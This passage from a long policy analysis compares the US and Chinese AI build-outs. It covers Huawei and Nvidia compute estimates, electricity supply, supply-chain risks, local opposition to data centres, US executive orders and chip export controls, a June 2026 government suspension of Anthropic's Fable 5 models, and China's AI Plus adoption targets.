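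Huawei's main constraint will also shift from memory to processors. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so its total compute is nearly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028 CXMT's expansion should cut the memory gap to 11 to 1, but Nvidia's newer chips will get 9 times as much compute per gigabyte, so Nvidia will still have about 100 times Huawei's total compute.

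Epoch AI also tried several assumptions more favorable to Huawei. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach 11 percent of Nvidia's output. If China's HBM production grew eighteenfold by the end of 2030, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, or 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia will probably make in 2028. Epoch AI's projection leaves out chips with slower memory because Huawei's published plans include none after the 950PR. This exclusion may be too strict, but another 750,000 such chips in 2028 would add only about 0.4 million H100-equivalents.

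The Council on Foreign Relations goes further, arguing that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's, but this does not fit Epoch AI's estimates. A hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, nearly four times what Nvidia is selling this year, so an increase of that size would close most or all of the very large gap between them.

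### Can larger systems, better software and cheap power make up the difference?

Some analysts think comparing single chips misses Huawei's strategy. Liao argues in *Huawei's Interconnect Bet* that the links between chips matter more than the speed of any one chip. Huawei's CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips to work as one machine, and its next system, due by the end of 2026, joins 8,192. Nvidia's standard rack joins 72. On paper, the 8,192-chip system performs about 17 times as many 4-bit operations as a rack of 72 B300s.

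Nvidia's machine connects its chips better than Huawei's does. In Nvidia's rack, every chip can exchange data with every other at full speed, all at once. Huawei cannot do this for thousands of chips, so it arranges them in tiers, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in a system. Distant chips share links that can become congested. This arrangement suits some models, especially those divided into many specialised parts, called experts, only a few of which process any given piece of text. Spreading the experts over more chips leaves each chip with less to store and run. Huawei has not published measurements of how well its largest system runs models this way.

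Better links let a developer use more of the chips' rated speed, but they don't add any chips. Huawei's entire 2026 output would fill about 180 of the new systems, and their combined rating would still be 880,000 H100-equivalents.

Software has the same effect, and there the evidence for Huawei has improved. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia after Huawei's own engineers failed to complete a run, according to Epoch AI. Then in June 2026 the delivery company Meituan announced that it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham tested this claim with the usual rule of thumb. LongCat uses about 48 billion parameters for each fragment of text, and Meituan trained it on 35 trillion fragments:

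$$6 \times (48 \times 10^{9}) \times (35 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.0 \times 10^{25} \text{ operations}$$

If the chips were older Ascend 910Bs running at 30 percent of their rated speed, the run would have taken about a month, which is believable. The model performs about as well as small American models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. So Chinese developers can train a large model on Chinese hardware, though DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, still appear to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important runs. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang seems to share the developers' opinion of the tools. Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026) quotes him as wanting Chinese hardware and software to go from "usable" to "easy to use".

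Cunningham also estimated that matching one of Nvidia's GB300s, which contain the B300, takes three to five Ascend chips for running models and eight to ten for training them. At three to one, Huawei's 1.5 million chips could run models roughly as fast as 500,000 GB300s, or about 8 percent of Nvidia's sales. At nine to one, they could train models roughly as fast as 167,000 GB300s, or 3 percent. The 8 percent overstates Huawei's position, because half of its chips have the slower memory and some of Nvidia's are faster than a GB300. Still, the estimates give the opposing case some support for serving users, where Huawei's share may be up to twice what rated speeds suggest, but not for training.

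The gap narrows further when price is taken into account. If Huawei's 950DT costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar. A Chinese company that mainly wants to run models may lose little by buying from Huawei, if it can get the chips.

Cheap power does even less to make up for missing chips. If Huawei's entire 2026 chip output used as much power per chip as its Horinger site, it would need around 2 gigawatts, which is very little for China. Electricity is also a small part of the cost. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the VNET campus in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, at $8.4 billion for 221 megawatts of computing equipment. Running that equipment for a year takes about 1.9 billion kilowatt-hours. At five US cents each, that would cost just under $100 million, little more than 1 percent of what the campus cost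 to build.

A 2025 forum discussion of Huawei's technology, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, includes the argument that China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030, because by then China might have its own extreme ultraviolet lithography machines and American companies might be short of power. Both conditions would have to hold. Epoch AI doubts that the Chinese machines will be ready before 2030, and how short of power the United States will be depends on its grid.

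### Electricity

China added 543 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. The United States added about 53 gigawatts, according to its Energy Information Administration, whose count excludes small rooftop systems. This ratio of about ten to one compares the most that power plants could produce, rather than the electricity they actually generate.

A data centre runs day and night. Solar panels produce nothing after dark, and over a year a Chinese solar farm averages only about 13 percent of its rated output. A wind farm averages about 24 percent. Roughly 315 gigawatts of China's additions were solar and 120 were wind, so their average output comes to

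$$315 \times 0.13 + 120 \times 0.24 \approx 70 \text{ gigawatts}$$

Even this average isn't firm supply, which is power available at any hour. To get firm supply from wind and sun, a data centre needs batteries, long transmission lines to places with different weather, or a coal or gas plant that can take over. Near Horinger, a state-owned company has built a plant that combines wind, solar and storage to supply the data centres there (pictured in Ma 2026, a Carnegie China commentary).

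Still, China has plenty of electricity for AI. The energy research firm BNEF expects Chinese data centres to use 329 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 2.4 percent of the country's electricity, according to The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026). That is an average of about 38 gigawatts, little more than half of what one year's new wind and solar farms produce. Fortune (2025) reported that people in China treat the supply of power for AI as settled.

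China's difficulty is location. Most of the demand for computing is in the east, while the cheap green power is in the west, Li and Yuan report in *Inner Mongolia flexing green computing, AI biz strengths* (2026), published by the state-owned China Daily. High prices and energy quotas hold back data centres around the eastern cities, so developers have gone to places like Ulanqab, which calls itself a capital of AI and is less than two hours from Beijing by train. Data centres there used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, 85 percent more than a year earlier, according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026). That averages about 920 megawatts for the whole city, less than the computing equipment at Colossus 2 alone can now draw.

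Much of the new space is empty. Zhang (2026) reports in *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes*, published in the state-run Global Times, that 460,000 of the 720,000 server racks in Ulanqab's main development zone are in operation. New buildings take time to fill, but inland Chinese data centres have also stood idle before because customers wanted capacity nearer the big cities, according to TechRadar's *China's Project Stargate rival is pushing new data centers across the country*. A shortage of chips would also leave space empty.

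In the United States, access to the electrical grid holds back the build-out. A developer that wants several hundred megawatts has to ask the local utility, whose engineers study whether the existing lines and substations can carry the load and what strengthening them would cost. New power plants go through a similar process, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that for a typical plant completed in 2023, the developer had first applied for a connection nearly five years earlier. Equipment is also slow to arrive. Utilities often wait two years or more for a large transformer, and makers of gas turbines have orders booked for years ahead. Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own electricity, as the builders of Colossus 2 did with gas turbines.

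If the United States gets 78 percent of Nvidia's 2026 chips, the same as its share of the world's new compute in the first half of the year, those chips will need roughly 10 to 15 gigawatts before cooling. This assumes they use power at the same rate as the chips in Colossus 2. The country added 53 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, but most of it was solar panels and batteries, and batteries only store electricity, so the new plants might produce 13 gigawatts on average. One year of Nvidia's chips could use nearly all of that, leaving little for factories, electric cars or chips from Google and Amazon.

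American companies are short of memory too, even though they are first in line for it. Nvidia buys about half of the world's HBM, Epoch AI estimates, but is considering cutting the memory in its next flagship well below the planned terabyte per chip, possibly to 192 gigabytes. AI orders and supply agreements take up about half of all available memory capacity, according to an estimate by the market researcher IDC reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Android Authority, December 2026). Phone buyers therefore pay for part of the AI build-out through higher prices.

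### Exposure to supply shocks

Both build-outs depend on goods that the other side, or an accident, could cut off. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Epoch used input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to follow chips into the products that contain them. It then modelled what would happen if Taiwan's supply failed or the two economies separated. China is probably more exposed partly because it has a much larger electronics industry, which needs chips for everything it assembles.

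Epoch AI estimates that a war over Taiwan would hurt China's economy as a whole more than America's, but the US could be hurt more in AI chips. American AI companies depend on TSMC's plants in Taiwan, while Huawei increasingly relies on SMIC. A war could therefore stop the American AI build-out almost completely. Bloomberg Economics, in an analysis carried by Insurance Journal (2026), estimated that a US-China war over the island would cost $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6 percent of world output.

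China's leverage is further up the supply chain. It has about 90 percent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires and supplies more than 5 percent of US chipmakers' equipment and materials, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). The consulting firm Deloitte also lists gallium, germanium and antimony as weak points. Gallium is used in power electronics and the lasers of optical links, and germanium in optical fibre, so data centres need both, as do chip factories.

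China introduced export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023 and for several rare earths in 2025. Exporters have to tell the Commerce Ministry who will use the material, and the ministry can refuse or delay the licence. This lets China restrict supplies to particular buyers without announcing a ban.

It is hard to judge how much this would slow American AI. Chipmakers use small quantities, which they can stockpile, and could pay far higher prices without adding much to the cost of a chip. But if a factory runs out, paying more may not help, because new mines and refineries take years to build. USCC's *Chained to China* (2025), a report by a commission that advises Congress, warns of a similar dependence on China for older types of chips, which do routine work in almost every electronic device. Chinese overproduction of these chips could drive other manufacturers out of business. China's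 mineral controls are so far mostly a threat, while American controls on HBM are already holding back Chinese output.

### Opposition to data centres

American data centres also need permission from the people who live near them. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures that would restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against the industry in nearly every one (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, November 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026). Opponents cite electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

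Some in the industry blame China for the opposition to American data centres. In August, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), the social media company X said that it had found about 200 accounts from a suspected Chinese network that posted against the data centres. They made up about one in a thousand of the 200,000 accounts that X had identified in its investigation, and nobody has shown that they changed any votes. In June, industry groups had admitted to Axios that they could not say how many such posts came from China. Elena Schlossberg, a campaigner in Northern Virginia, told Axios that the opposition was organic: "I talk to people, all over the country".

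People on the other side of the argument, who oppose slowing down, invoke China more openly. Capelouto (2026), in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, describes it as their all-purpose bogeyman. The argument has even reached the small city of Linn Valley, where one resident told a council meeting in August that the country must embrace AI or fall behind China. Another replied that the United States already had over 5,000 data centres to China's 449. Linn Valley's *U.S. vs. China* (2026), a page on the city's website, traces these numbers to a commercial directory and cautions against drawing conclusions from them. The figure for China is also less than half the number that Everlyn and colleagues mapped.

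Two broadcasters visited Ulanqab in November and emphasised different things. CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom* (2026) describes "smooth sailing" for Chinese AI companies, in contrast to the opposition in the United States. Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres* (2026) reports that data centres are replacing potato farms and that the boom raises questions about water in a drought-prone region. Lee's later CNA video, *From potato farms to data centres* (2026), adds the loss of grazing land and worries about local people's livelihoods.

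Both accounts are probably right. People in Ulanqab and Virginia share some worries, above all about water, but residents of Ulanqab can't force a vote on a data centre. The companies' easy progress there is therefore weak evidence that residents approve, though Chinese developers do face one less cause of delay.

American opposition slows AI only if developers struggle to find other sites, and the evidence suggests that most rejected projects go somewhere else. The country has more than 3,000 counties, and 41 measures cover very few of them. Training works almost as well in one state as in another. The United States has also continued to increase its share of the world's new compute as the opposition has grown.

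Moving to another site still takes time, because few sites can get power soon. A developer that loses one may have to join another utility's queue, and delays are expensive. If opposition delayed every American site by three months, with compute growing about 2.6-fold a year, the American stock of compute would be about a fifth smaller than otherwise, and the lead over China would shrink from a factor of seven to about five and a half. Forty-one local measures are unlikely to have an effect anywhere near that large, though bans by several states with spare power might.

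Some projects could also move abroad, where American companies would still own the compute but another government would control the territory. This carries its own risks. In April, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre expansion and disrupt investment from the Gulf.

Local opposition is also a poor substitute for any kind of restraint discussed in debates about AI safety. A town can refuse a data center, but it has no say over what the developer trains elsewhere. A developer short of electricity would have to choose between serving customers and training its next model, and if it feared falling behind, it might well cut back on serving customers first.

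## How does the aim of staying ahead shape US policy?

The federal government, unlike a town, could limit what AI developers train. Since January 2025 it has mostly chosen not to, and President Trump and his officials have usually said this is needed to stay ahead. They have given the same reason for selling advanced chips to China and for withholding them.

### Orders written for a race

Trump revoked Joe Biden's main order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the legal notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. That order had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Three days later, in the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump told agencies to identify everything they had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted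 with a new policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The new order's stated purposes are human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, and it does not mention China.

The rivalry is much plainer in the plan that Trump commissioned in that order, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). It compares AI to the space race and argues that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, read it as a plan for supremacy in a race with China.

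In the electricity chapter of its AI Action Plan, the White House argues that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while "China has rapidly built out ...". The plan's remedies, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), include exempting more data centres from environmental review, opening federal land to them, keeping existing power plants from closing early and connecting reliable new ones faster. According to the White House, Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centres on 23 July 2025, the day the plan appeared. That December, the Environmental Protection Agency set up a working group to advise companies on permits, according to Dentons' *Executive Order Establishes National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

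These measures probably help less than the chapter suggests. Federal environmental review applies mainly to projects that need federal land, money or permits, and many data centres need none of these. They usually wait longest for a utility to connect them, and a faster federal permit does not shorten that wait.

The White House has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. The Action Plan proposed only to steer federal money away from states with burdensome AI rules, and promised not to interfere with "prudent laws". Republicans in Congress wanted an outright ban on enforcing such rules. After the Senate removed a ten-year ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1, they tried again in November 2025 (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Trump acted without Congress the next month. In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*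 (White House, 2025), he described the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and argued that American companies could win only if freed from cumbersome regulation.

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so Trump turned to lawsuits and federal funding. He told the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to list the most onerous laws, and states with laws on the list would lose access to part of the remaining federal broadband money.

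Competition with China is a weak reason for most of Trump's effort to override state AI laws. His main practical complaint is that fifty sets of rules burden companies, especially start-ups, but the companies that train frontier models can afford lawyers in every state. His other complaints, about ideological bias and interstate commerce, have little to do with China. He also told his advisers not to ask Congress to override state laws on data centre infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms, even though laws of this kind are the most likely to slow the build-out.

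Members of Congress have since begun to negotiate what to offer in exchange for overriding state AI laws. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, drafted a House bill that would override them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, Senate negotiators offered more in exchange for the override. Their draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

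Trump's approach to unsafe models relies on developers' voluntary cooperation. Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which he signed on 2 June 2026, the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, some of which the developer and the government choose together. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. Trump attributes America's lead in AI partly to its refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

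Trump had postponed a similar order in May because he worried that it could dull the country's technological edge, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, according to a comparison of the texts in Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. That is about as long as the gap between the best public closed models and China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the worry had some basis. But a review delays only the release. The developer can keep training its next model and use the finished one for its own research, so even a compulsory 90-day review would shorten the lead by much less than three months.

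### Chip controls, tightened and loosened

Export controls are meant to preserve the lead by holding China back. Washington has changed them often:

| Date | Decision | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bans chips as capable as Nvidia's A100 | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Extends the ban to chips that Nvidia had altered to comply | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory | Tighter |
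| January 2025 | Issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Tighter on paper |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July and August 2025 | Lets H20 sales resume for 15 percent of the revenue | Looser |
| December 2025 | Approves the H200 for 25 percent of the revenue | Looser |
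| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese companies' use of chips abroad | Tighter |

The early rules set technical thresholds, and Nvidia designed chips to fall just below them. The H20 was its answer to the 2023 rule.

Biden's AI Diffusion Rule would have sorted countries into tiers and put export controls on some AI models as well as chips. The Trump administration dropped it amid protests from industry and allied governments, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the latest rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

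Approving the H200 was a much bigger step than allowing the H20 again. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculates that the H200 has over six times the H20's processing power and nine times the maximum the export thresholds allow. But Trump refused to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a version of its newer Blackwell chip. The 25 percent payment is hard to explain on security grounds, since it doesn't limit what the buyer does with the chip.

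The Commerce Department's latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's rated speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For the H100 that comes to 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold is equal to

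$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{1{,}979 \times 8} \approx 760 \text{ H100s}$$

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent roughly a million H100-equivalents abroad. A cluster of 760 is far too small to train a frontier model, so the rule covers nearly all the rented compute that matters for training. If the rule ended all renting, the share of the world's AI compute that Chinese companies can use would fall from about 14 percent to 9. The drop may be smaller, because existing data centres have 90 days to obtain a licence and the government can grant one.

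Pressure from House Democrats is a more direct explanation for the rule's timing than a desire for leverage at the summit. *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they were already asking for records on whether officials had mishandled the investigation of Megaspeed, the Singaporean company accused of diverting Nvidia chips. In an unusual announcement, the Commerce Department's export control office (BIS, 2026) credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

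### Does selling chips to China protect the lead?

CFR argues for strict controls because it thinks compute is America's only real advantage. It judges that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. In its export scenario, three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make itself for years. If the chips were split among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, each company would have enough chips for a data centre almost three times as powerful as the largest one operating in December 2025, when CFR wrote.

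The effect on the American lead is large but not decisive. At the end of 2025 the United States had about 14.4 million H100-equivalents and China 1.9 million. If the United States gets 78 percent of the chips Nvidia sells in 2026, it adds another 18 million, while Huawei adds 0.9 million to China's stock. An H200 counts as one H100, so three million of them would change the ratio between the two countries at the end of 2026 from the first figure here to the second:

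$$\frac{14.4 + 18}{1.9 + 0.9} \approx 11.6 \qquad\qquad \frac{14.4 + 18}{1.9 + 0.9 + 3} \approx 5.6$$

These figures are rough and leave out new smuggling and the chips that Google and Amazon design. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so halving the ratio would save Chinese developers about five months. The 600,000 H200s now waiting in Hong Kong would save them about six weeks.

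Nvidia argues for selling to China on the grounds that export controls help create the competitor they are supposed to hold back. Most AI developers write software for Nvidia's chips, and moving it to another company's chips takes months. As long as Chinese developers can buy from Nvidia, they have little reason to switch. If they can't, they learn to use Huawei's chips, their purchases fund Huawei's research, and in time Huawei can offer the world a complete alternative. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made a similar argument in defense of the H20 decision in July 2025, saying that the United States should sell China enough to keep its developers hooked on American technology.

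Meituan's decision to train LongCat 2.0 on Chinese chips is some evidence for this, since a shortage of Nvidia chips encourages such choices. But the argument also depends on Nvidia's sales taking customers away from Huawei, and at present they would take few. Huawei cannot get enough memory to meet existing demand. It could sell nearly every chip it makes with or without H200s on the market, so the imports would mostly add to China's compute.

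Beijing has weakened the arguments both for and against chip controls by turning American chips away. CFR called China's refusal of the H20 almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. But nearly a year after Trump approved the much better H200, Beijing still has not allowed large-scale imports. This may still be a tactic, but it looks more like a decision to accept slower progress now to help China's own chip industry. The feared influx of H200s has therefore not happened, nor has the dependence on American chips that was supposed to justify selling them. On balance, the case for controls is stronger over the next few years, while China is short of chips. Over a decade or more, Nvidia's argument could prove right if controls significantly speed up Huawei's progress.

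Sales to China also use up production that other buyers want. CFR estimates that three million H200s would be about 9 percent of the compute Nvidia makes in 2026, while Epoch AI estimates 13 percent. Selling them to China would hurt American companies that are short of chips, but it might not affect those that are short of electricity.

### American chips abroad

The US wants to sell its technology everywhere, which is in tension with its wish to keep that technology from China. The White House wrote in its Action Plan that leaving foreign demand for AI unmet would be an "unforced error", because other countries would then turn to rivals. Trump therefore set up a programme to sell these countries complete packages. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* requires each industry proposal to include chips, data storage, cloud services, models and applications.

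Customers don't have to take the whole package, though. The commentary *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, Feldgoise and Dohmen, 2026) describes how American chips around the world now run Chinese models. Because the best Chinese models are open-weight, any company with chips can download one and sell access to it. At least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. Chinese developers can gain both influence and revenue from this. Moonshot, for example, requires companies that sell access to its Kimi K3 model to negotiate terms once their annual sales pass $20 million.

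The November rule mostly doesn't affect this business. It covers compute provided to or for Chinese companies, which ordinarily excludes an American provider running a downloaded Chinese model for a customer in Brazil. Washington could forbid the use of Chinese models on American chips, but it would have to police what software runs in thousands of data centres, and customers might respond by buying chips from someone else. If American developers released open-weight models as good as Kimi K3, they could compete for these customers without a ban. Officials have favoured open models since the Action Plan, but the best American one still trails the best Chinese one.

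The aim of staying ahead has led to an argument over who should own the data centres. In their June 2026 proposal for an allied build-out, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue that no democracy, not even the United States, can build enough on its own, and that a coalition should pool its land, power, capital and suppliers. Their financial model ranks countries by how attractive they are as sites for a data centre. The United States and the United Arab Emirates rank highest and Germany lowest, mainly because project times differ. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. If India built a year faster, it would rise from fifth to second.

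The model's results are a good argument against relying on tax breaks. For an American data centre, losing the usual state tax incentives costs only about 60 percent as much as a year's delay, and moderate tariffs on servers cost about a third as much as that delay. The model is less useful for deciding which countries to trust. The United Arab Emirates ranks near the top because projects there move fast, but it is not a democracy, and it would drop to fourth if war in the region delayed projects by a year and a half. A coalition also gives more governments a say over the chips. That could help if the members wanted to agree on limits, but it would slow any decision that required all of them to agree.

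Washington's latest rule fits this proposal only partly. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, but it exempts companies headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one. The rule reduces smuggling through unknown companies but makes the host countries more dependent on American ones, which may make a coalition of equals harder to build.

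### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Ten days after Trump ruled out mandatory licensing, his administration forced Anthropic, one of the country's leading AI developers, to withdraw its best models. That week, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5, which the company shared with only a few organisations because of its hacking abilities. On 12 June 2026, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national.

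American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the directive covered foreign customers in California and even Anthropic's foreign employees. As Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to the most advanced models.

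Amazon researchers prompted the directive by reporting a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that no developer can yet make a model's safeguards perfect, so the same standard would halt every new release in the industry. In Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said the company's reckless response to the problems had led to the controls.

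The US government let selected government organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June (*Fable's Return and Fallout*). Four days later, it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Lutnick said the review would "strengthen America's leadership in AI". The government had also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

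For eighteen days, the United States restrained its own developers without waiting for Beijing to do the same, because officials judged that a released model threatened the country's security. The episode counts against the view that the United States cannot restrain them while China is racing.

The directive is weaker evidence that Washington would slow AI development. It stopped people from using two models but did not order Anthropic to stop training new ones. Officials also worried that foreigners would get hold of an American capability, so withdrawal served the aim of staying ahead. A limit on training would be a harder test of Washington's willingness to slow down, because the government would have to give up some of its lead for safety.

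The legal basis was also weak. Garekar (2026) points out in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that the administration used export law because the United States has no law on AI safety. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. The November rule deleted the export category that Biden's officials had created for models, a move away from standing rules. Any future halt will probably depend on another letter to a single company unless Congress passes something like the Senate draft.

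### Who gains from these policies?

Nvidia has the clearest interest in selling to China, which provided 20 to 25 percent of its revenue before the controls. If an H200 sells for $27,000, the 600,000 in Hong Kong are worth about $16 billion. The US government also has an interest in such sales, since a 25 percent share of that sum would be about $4 billion.

Quick permits are worth a great deal to companies that build data centres, whatever China does. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that a year's delay at a 100-megawatt site costs $500 million, which implies about $5 billion for a one-gigawatt site. These companies also benefit from federal help with exports and from the exemption in the November rule.

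Anthropic supports strict chip controls on security grounds, but like other developers of frontier models, it also gains commercially when the controls weaken its Chinese competitors. David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to Trump, responded to Amodei's call for a slowdown in September by accusing him of seeking rules that would protect established companies from newer ones. Sacks added that AI companies face huge liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has dismissed the risks of AI as overblown, and a slowdown would probably reduce demand for his chips. These commercial motives are a reason to check each person's claims against evidence from people with less at stake, although they don't show that any of the claims are wrong.

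AI companies and investors also spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI regulation, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These contributions show what donors want, but not whether the money changed any particular decision.

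Nvidia's influence is best documented in the case of the H20 chip, where its head, Jensen Huang, negotiated the terms of sale directly with Trump. Trump told reporters in August 2025 that he had asked Huang for 20 percent of the revenue and that they had settled on 15. No comparable account exists of why Trump approved the H200 four months later. CFR attributes the decision partly to a belief that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor, which Nvidia had been arguing. Nvidia may have persuaded him, or he may have reached the same view on his own.

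Trump was due to sign the order on reviewing new models on 21 May but postponed it, saying that he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The review period then shrank from 90 days to 30. It is reasonable to infer that the calls contributed to this change, although nobody has published what the callers asked for. The calls cannot explain why the review is voluntary, because the May draft already ruled out mandatory licensing.

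## What does China's government want from AI?

China's government also wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, according to *Full Stack*, a study by Chan, Smith and colleagues from the research institute RAND. But the numbers in the government's main AI programme measure how widely people use AI, not how capable the best Chinese model is.

### Targets for adoption

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) sets out the AI Plus programme, under which ministries and provinces are to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The target is for adoption of new smart devices and AI agents to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Individual sectors have separate plans. The manufacturing plan, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*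 (translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University), provides for 1,000 benchmark enterprises.

The adoption target is easier to reach than it sounds because it counts devices as well as agents, and new phones and computers increasingly come with AI built in. The government is also adding AI devices to its consumer goods subsidies, according to Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*. Getting AI to do useful work inside an organisation takes longer. Ma says a hospital, for example, would need months or years to fit a model to its procedures, computer systems and legal duties, and that too few investors are patient enough to pay for such work.

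The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which the National People's Congress adopted in March, extends AI Plus. Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one, in DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). According to the English translation from WKO, Austria's chamber of commerce, the plan promises cheaper computing for small companies, a national system for assigning computing jobs to data centres, and feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters.

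Many of these data centres are in the west. The government's Eastern Data, Western Computing programme steers them to inland regions with cheap land and power, to serve users in the crowded east. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) describes a layout of eight hubs, ten clusters and three zones that pair computing with electricity supply. It puts China's AI computing capacity at 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, 177 percent more than a year earlier.

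The official goal for 2030 is 9,800 exaflops, according to the Hangzhou government's *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (2026). That is surprisingly modest. Over four and a half years, it requires yearly growth of only

$$\left(\frac{9{,}800}{2{,}185}\right)^{1/4.5} - 1 \approx 40 \text{ percent}$$

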